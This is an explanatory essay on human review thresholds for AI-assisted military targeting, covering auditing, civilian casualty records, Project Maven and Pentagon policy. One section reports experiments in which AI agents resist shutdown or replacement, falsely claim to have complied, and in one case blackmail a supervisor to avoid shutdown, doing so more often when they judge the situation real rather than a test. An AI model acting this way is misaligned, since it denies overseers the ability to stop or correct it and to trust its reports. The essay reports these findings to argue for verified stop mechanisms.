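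Asking a human first isn't always the best policy, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code is for. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The best policy for both the user and the assistant therefore includes sometimes acting without permission.

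The assistant in this example has no bad motive, and simple fixes can backfire. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the machine defer less. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. This is another reason to send the reviewer the raw images along with the label.

Whether a weapon is required to wait should not depend on whether it calculates that waiting is better. The game is more useful for predicting that a design will come under strain when the software is confident, the reviewers are weak, or the reviewer has less information than the machine.

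### Do current models stop when told to?

Several recent experiments have tested language models that work as agents, meaning they can use software tools as well as write text. Most models usually accept being stopped, but the results vary widely between models and situations.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest rate for a single model on one type of work was 11.7 percent. Some models carried on even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine, often because the work was unfinished. When a budget warning included an order to stop, one model tried to finish faster.

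Without the check, most models complied less often. Some also stopped when they shouldn't have, including one that followed 26 of 32 fake stop orders the researchers had hidden in files. A stop order to a weapon therefore needs proof of who sent it, though proof alone doesn't ensure that the weapon will stop.

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to the penalty example. Twelve models could take one marshmallow per round for up to 15 rounds, or wait and receive three at the end. A user then instructed them to wait. Nine models mostly waited, two nearly always took the larger, per-round reward, and one misunderstood when the session ended. One of the two that refused was Claude Opus 4.6, but its successor waited in all 20 trials, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour between versions. The marshmallows were only words in a text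 reply, so the test provides little evidence about actions with real effects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much more resistance when the decision concerned the agent itself, such as handing its work to a replacement. Across fifteen models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such decisions in 26.4 percent of episodes, and the rate ranged from 4 to 64 percent by model. In 43 percent of those cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had not taken the step it promised or claimed. Testers should therefore check that a weapon has actually stopped and not rely on the message it sends back.

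A 2025 experiment came closer to Hamilton's story. Thorstad recounts that a Claude 4 model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 did this in 55.1 percent of the samples where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model that does well in a test it can recognise may therefore not do as well in real use.

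None of these experiments involved a weapon. Colijn and Podar imagine an autonomous unit, ordered to "defend at all costs", that ignores a recall when the fighting dies down, but they don't test this. If a weapon relies on such models to obey a hold, the experiments justify testing whether it does so late in a mission with valuable targets in view, but not assuming that it will disobey.

### When speed keeps the crew in danger

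Targeting software can also endanger its operators when it works correctly. Suppose a drone crew works within range of enemy fire, and each strike it supports carries a 0.05 percent chance that one of the crew is killed or wounded. At 20 strikes a shift, the risk is about 1 percent per shift. If new software finds targets twice as fast and the crew supports 40 strikes a shift, the risk rises to about 2 percent per shift, or about 45 percent over 30 shifts, although no single strike has become more dangerous and nobody has decided to accept more risk.

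Three rules would bring that decision to a person:

- Predicted harm to operators, supervisors or maintenance crews has its own trigger, separate from the casualty estimate for civilians.
- The value of the target can't offset that harm.
- A named commander outside the mission must approve any case that crosses the trigger.

The first rule needs a minimum risk threshold, because the risk to a crew in a war is never zero. A threshold of 0.1 percent per strike would match the danger-close standard. The rule also needs a running total of risk, since each of the 40 strikes in the example would stay below that threshold. Limiting the total to 1 percent per crew per week, for instance, would trigger a review during the first fast shift.

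Three invented cases show why the second rule matters. Under the offset formula, the system multiplies the risk to the crew by 10,000 points, subtracts the value of the target, and refers the case to a human if the result is above zero.

| Target | Risk to the crew | Target value | Result | With the offset | With a separate 0.1% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply depot | 0.2% | 5 | 15 | Refer | Refer |
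| Truck about to leave | 0.4% | 50 | −10 | Proceed | Refer |
| Rocket launcher | 2% | 1,000 | −800 | Proceed | Refer |

With the offset, the commander reviews only the case that is safest for the crew, whereas the separate trigger refers all three. The commander may well approve the strike on the launcher if its rockets threaten a crowded base.

Danger-close practice leaves the decision to the ground commander, who usually accepts the risk to protect the same troops who bear it. The third rule seems to conflict with this practice, but a targeting staff that keeps a drone crew in place gets credit for the strikes while the crew takes the risk. The officer who approves keeping the crew there should therefore not be someone whose success depends on the number of targets hit. If the crew comes under attack, its own commander should decide, because an outsider would be too slow.

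The strongest objection to these rules is the delay they cause. If staying in position carries a risk of 0.03 percent a minute, a ten-minute wait for an answer adds 0.3 percent, three times the trigger. The default while waiting should therefore be to hold fire and let the crew move or take cover, which protects both the crew and the people near the target. The outside commander can also approve a limited amount of risk before the mission, so that only cases above that limit need to be referred. The time a crew spends exposed during any referral, including one made to protect civilians, should count as part of the burden of review in the referral rule.

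The crew also needs the power to break off without asking. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a stop button is of little use unless it is clear who may press it and on what evidence. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while incidents of economic and social harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to do so. These were not military cases, but a drone crew could also lack the means or the authority.

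Crews may still fail to stop a mission even when they have the authority and a button to do so. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked past a marked stop button. He later died. Crews should therefore practise stopping a mission, and commanders should not treat a stop that proves unnecessary as a failure.

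### Who takes the blame

The operator who approved a strike is the easiest person to blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct gauge for a critical water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a clogging problem that helped start the accident but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident,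 a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

Elish argues that an account covering only the operators leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what they could see and do, though she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. A strike reviewer could easily end up in the same position. If a reviewer approves a strike on the truck after 40 seconds and the two figures turn out to be villagers, the log shows one name and one click. It may not show that the screen left out the figures, that 30 other cases were waiting, or that someone had loosened the threshold two days earlier.

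A record should name the person who set each threshold, with the value, the date, the reasons and the evidence, and should keep the same details for every later change. It should also name the people who chose the default action, the number of reviewers on each shift and the images that appear in a referral. Investigators could then compare each person's share of the blame with the control that person had. The commanders whose decisions appear in the record should not be able to edit it.

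Records can also make the problem worse. Requiring the reviewer to tick a box saying "I have examined all the evidence" mainly protects the people who designed the process. A better form would let the reviewer record that there was too little time or that an image was missing, and repeated complaints would go to the person responsible for the threshold. A reviewer who had enough time and clear evidence of civilians but approved the strike anyway should still be held accountable, and the same record would show that the reviewer had both.

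Reviewers can suffer psychological harm as well as blame. A reviewer may watch people on a screen for hours, approve an attack on them and later learn that they were civilians. Doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own values can cause lasting distress, which psychologists call "moral injury". The distress is plausibly worse when reviewers are responsible for a decision they don't really control, because they can neither change the outcome nor disown it. Commanders can limit the strain by rotating reviewers, offering confidential care and letting people step away from reviewing without a penalty. They should also tell reviewers what their decisions led to, with support available, so that they aren't left to guess.

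### Soldiers already accept risk

The obvious objection to special protection for operators is that danger is part of military service. Commanders have always sent people on missions they might not survive, and a commander who refused to risk anyone could not defend a town. If an officer may order a crew to hold a position, it may seem odd to object when software recommends the same thing.

People who volunteer for military service consent to obey lawful orders from commanders who are supposed to know the situation and have a reason for the risk. That consent doesn't extend to letting a program value their lives at 50 points. But consent is only part of the answer, because conscripts never gave it and civilian contractors may have agreed to much less.

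Command responsibility is a stronger reason to refer the decision to a human. An officer who orders a crew to stay knows who is in danger, can hear their objections, can change the order, and must answer for the result. A weight in a scoring formula can't replace that officer's judgment, because the engineer who chose it may never have imagined this crew, and the commander who benefits from it may not know it exists.

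This reply is limited because commanders also make trades without stating them, and some make them badly. A senior officer who sets a risk limit in advance, understands what it permits and signs for it may act more responsibly than one who gives a hurried order over the radio. Software can then apply that limit, provided it refers every case that exceeds the limit to a person.

Protecting operators must not shift the danger to civilians, for example by using a larger warhead so the crew can return sooner. Risk to operators should therefore trigger its own referral to a human and never cancel one triggered by risk to civilians.

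## Checking thresholds against what happened

Every threshold is based on a prediction that cases not referred to a human can go ahead without one. Commanders can test this prediction before they rely on the software and again once it is in use. Both tests require someone to find out what happened on the ground, and armed forces have often left that work to outsiders.

### Replays, silent running and staged cases

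In a replay, engineers give the software the images, records and forecasts that staff had before a past strike, and check whether it would have referred the decision to a human. They must exclude any later updates to the data. If the database now lists the Minab school correctly, the software would stop the strike in a replay that used today's records, but that wouldn't show that it could have stopped the strike in February.

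The software can also run alongside human staff without showing its results to the people deciding on strikes. It receives the live feeds and records which proposals it would have referred, and auditors then study the disagreements. If the staff struck a truck that the software would have referred, either the software raised a false alarm or the staff missed something. These trials also give a realistic count of referrals, so a headquarters can learn that it needs ten more reviewers before lives depend on them. Agreement between the software and the staff doesn't prove that both are right, because they may share a mistake. At Minab, both would have worked from a record that listed the school as a naval building.

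Some cases are too rare to wait for, such as a squad whose tracking device has failed or a clinic that opened yesterday. Testers can stage these on a training range with actors and no live weapons, and can cut the radio link to check the default action. A staged case tests everything from the sensor to the reviewer's answer, whereas planted test cases measure only the reviewer. But testers can stage only what they have thought of. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only in part, and that in practice the battlefield has become a testing ground.

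### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose engineers run 300 independent test cases that should all go to a human, and the system refers every one. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Higher miss rates would make a result with no misses even less likely, so the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 percent. The 3 ÷ n rule of thumb comes from this calculation. In a headquarters where 100 cases a day need a human decision, a 1 percent miss rate would still mean an average of one miss a day. A single miss among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, and three misses would raise it to about 2.6 percent.

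Only cases that needed a referral count towards the 300. If a test set contains 300 trucks and only 30 of them should go to a human, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent even if the system refers all 30. The other 270 trucks show how often the system raises false alarms.

Engineers who adjust the threshold after a miss need new cases to test it on. A clean result on the same 300 cases would show only that they had fitted the threshold to those cases.

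Test cases are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 cases are video clips from ten flights, 30 from each. Clips from one flight share the same weather, camera and neighbourhood, so the system may get all 30 right for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 clips amount to only ten independent tests, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 percent.

Old cases with a known answer are seldom representative either. Most are ones that somebody investigated, often because many people died or a journalist asked questions, and a miss that killed one farmer may not be among them. The cases may also include too few from some conditions. If 290 of the 300 cases took place by day, the system has been tested on only ten at night, and its miss rate in the dark could again be as high as 26 percent.

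### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

Once a system is in use, its misses are hard to find because they are among the cases that no reviewer saw. The only dependable way to find them is to review a random sample of those cases.

In the first invented example, a threshold of three or more people referred 200 of 1,000 daily proposals and missed 20 of the 100 that needed a human. The headquarters can't see how many were missed, but it can estimate the number by auditing a sample. Suppose auditors examine 80 of the 800 unreferred cases each day and find 20 misses over ten days. That miss rate of 2.5 percent suggests 20 misses a day among all 800. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 13 and 31. At three minutes a case, the audit takes four hours of work a day.

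The auditors shouldn't belong to the team that proposes strikes or know which cases the software passed, so their sample should include some cases it referred to a human. They should review part of the sample before the strikes, when finding an error can still save someone, and part afterwards, when there is evidence of the result. They can also review a larger share of the cases near the threshold, as long as they correct for this when estimating the total number of errors.

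The results mean little unless the auditors know which threshold was in force. If someone raised the threshold on the sixth day, a ten-day average doesn't describe performance under either threshold. The log of who changed each threshold, and why, is therefore as useful to auditors as to investigators. The software should also record with every decision which version of the threshold was in force. Updates to the classifier, the maps and the population tables belong in the same log, since each can change which cases the system refers even when the threshold stays the same.

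### Too few referrals, too many, or the wrong ones

Four invented thresholds show what the audit can reveal. Each faces 1,000 proposals, of which 100 need a human decision.

| Threshold | Referrals | Necessary referrals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well set | 190 | 95 | 5 |
| Refers too little | 40 | 38 | 62 |
| Refers too much | 700 | 98 | 2 |
| Refers the wrong cases | 190 | 25 | 75 |

A threshold that refers the wrong cases can send reviewers as many proposals as a well-set one, so a commander who tracks only the workload can't tell them apart. Moving the limit won't do much to fix the faulty threshold. It needs to use a different indicator, such as the age of the record instead of the match score.

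The reviewers' approval rate is a poor substitute for the audit. If they approve nearly everything, the threshold may be sending them too many cases, or they may have stopped checking. Planting test cases with known errors can help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers catch the planted errors but approve almost every real referral, they are probably receiving too many cases that don't need review.

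The basic rule for referrals also implies how often reviewers should stop a wrongful strike among cases just over the threshold. If a wrongful strike counts as 1,000 times as bad as a review, they should stop about one per 1,000 of these cases, because the cases are barely worth reviewing. If they stop one in 50, similar wrongful strikes just under the threshold are probably going ahead without review, and the command should refer more cases. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of reviews, but a few hundred are enough to show that a threshold is wrong by a factor of 20.

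### Comparing forecasts with casualties

Analysts also need to check the forecasts used to apply a casualty limit. They can't judge a forecast by a single result, so they have to compare forecasts with results across groups of strikes, as in this invented example.

| Forecast for each strike | Strikes | Total forecast | Casualties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 to 5 | 80 | 200 | 210 |
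| 6 to 20 | 20 | 240 | 120 |
| All strikes | 300 | 440 | 370 |

The forecasts look slightly too cautious overall, but the total combines two opposite errors. Forecasts for the most dangerous strikes are twice as high as they should be, while strikes with a forecast of zero caused 40 casualties. Multiplying the forecasts by a correction factor would leave the zeros unchanged, so the analysts have to find out why each of those forecasts failed. If the cause was misidentification, as it often is, the remedy is a stricter check on identification. The casualty count must also include the wounded, as the American forecast does, or the forecasts will look too high.

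The Pentagon still hadn't made such a comparison when a 2018 study called for one. It could also help commanders by showing where the method overestimates harm and restricts them unnecessarily. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings regularly caused casualties that nobody had expected when the strikes were approved. The 2017 strike in Mosul was one of these. Bad weather had blocked video of the building for two days, and planners skipped even an informal estimate because the snipers were an immediate threat and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were there.

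The Pentagon says that its method is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis. CJCSI 5840.01, the Joint Chiefs' July 2024 instruction on civilian harm, requires reviews of the estimation method. No results of such a review appear to be public. Lewis blamed the earlier inaction on a lack of dedicated resources and of an office responsible for the work.

### Whose count to use

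A comparison of forecast and actual casualties is only as reliable as the casualty count. The American-led coalition against Islamic State accepted that it had killed 1,417 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimates that it killed at least 8,300. A forecast of 1,500 deaths in total would be close to the coalition's figure but less than a fifth of Airwars' estimate.

The Pentagon and Airwars sometimes agree closely about individual strikes. For 2025, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for 153 civilian deaths, excluding those from its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the official report with Airwars' own records from Yemen. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths in the attack on the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had counted at least 84, and five in a strike on a home in Sanaa,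 where Airwars had first recorded three or four. But Airwars documented at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign, and the Pentagon accepted only three incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from incidents that the Pentagon didn't accept at all, which an auditor who relied on the official list would mark as harmless.

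The official record for Somalia is even thinner. After a strike near El Buur on April 1, 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Those were the only civilian casualties it acknowledged from more than a decade of operations there, although its internal documents listed seven reports of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone (The Intercept, 2020). These reports don't prove harm, but it is hard to see how the command could have ruled them out, since none of the 150 people Amnesty International interviewed about American strikes in Somalia had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the strikes.

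Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. It has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### Project Maven in Somalia

Somalia was also one of the first places where the United States used AI to look for targets. In December 2017, the Pentagon's Project Maven introduced computer vision, software that detects objects in drone video, at an air base used by American special forces. The date comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept on November 18, compares Airwars's records for the two years before and after December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

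| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflects a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. Roughly nine strikes harmed civilians before and a little over 30 did after. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

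The comparison can't show that AI caused the harm, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without AI.

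The records have limits too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a different organisation took over the recording partway through the second period. The same page lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The analysis includes at least 104 in only four years, so it probably covers strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement.

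Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, and it matters because Maven's supporters claim those benefits. A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians.

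The Pentagon could make a much better comparison using its own logs, by comparing strikes made with and without Maven's help in the same months and under the same rules. Maven has rarely been publicly linked to particular strikes. In one case, Central Command's chief technology officer said it had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

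### The vehicle at Barisha

One case in Shabibi's account shows that a decision can be disputed even when the detection behind it was correct. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

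The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

The software succeeded by the usual measure of a detector, because there was a vehicle on the road. Testing a threshold instead means checking whether the system would have required someone to establish who was inside before anyone fired. A person did decide at Barisha, but nothing public shows what that person saw or how long they had to look at it.

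The rejected claim also affects later tests. If engineers replay the raid with the military's finding as the correct answer, a system that approves the attack passes, even though the same result is a miss if Barakat is right. When the outcome of a test case is disputed, engineers should record both answers and report how much the miss rate depends on which one they use.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices since 2025

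Counting civilian casualties can lead to fewer of them. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* says that Dan McNeill, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, asked for civilian casualty figures when nobody was collecting them. Within two years of changes based on the data, civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by 70 percent. People still had to act on the data, but without it they would not have known what to change.

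In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to do this throughout the armed forces, including a shared database of civilian harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and the database was on track to open that October. Also in February, senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped funding the database and the steering committee stopped meeting.

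The inspector general concluded that the department may be failing to comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the findings but disagreed that a plan was needed to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff said the armed forces were still meeting their legal obligations.

The civilian-protection staff has shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had 16 and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine, and officials told Turse (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026) that those who remain may not investigate major incidents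 such as the Minab strike. The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, but the assistant can't interview witnesses.

Hegseth regarded the programme as a distraction from "maximum lethality". When he asked his commanders about it in early 2025, none chose to abolish it, and Central Command's leaders warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It is still unproven that the cuts contributed to the deaths at Minab, where the faulty record predated the cuts by years. The cuts' effect on later checks is clearer. In May 2026, the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them.

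In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring part of the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. Seventy people could investigate some strikes, but on the first day of the Iran campaign each of them would have received 14 new ones.

### Britain's missing records

Britain is also buying AI for targeting. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools under a four-year programme called Asgard, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics doubt that the ministry could tell whether such tools harm civilians. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, lists the ministry's failure to record civilian harm among the main concerns about its plans.

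The ministry's own review, which the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) summarised in April, found that preventing civilian harm is "deeply embedded" in its culture, above all among targeting staff. According to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026), the review also found that adequate systems to track and investigate harm after a strike don't exist, have fallen into disuse or couldn't cope with a larger war. The review recommended new procedures and more use of open sources, such as videos that residents post online.

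Careful staff can prevent some harm without good records, but they can't learn from unrecorded mistakes. In ten years of bombing Islamic State, Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian. Airwars lost a tribunal case for the documents on that death, though the judges warned that publishing no procedure at all could undermine public confidence, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. Engineers testing a new threshold against the errors Britain has acknowledged in that campaign would have only one test case.
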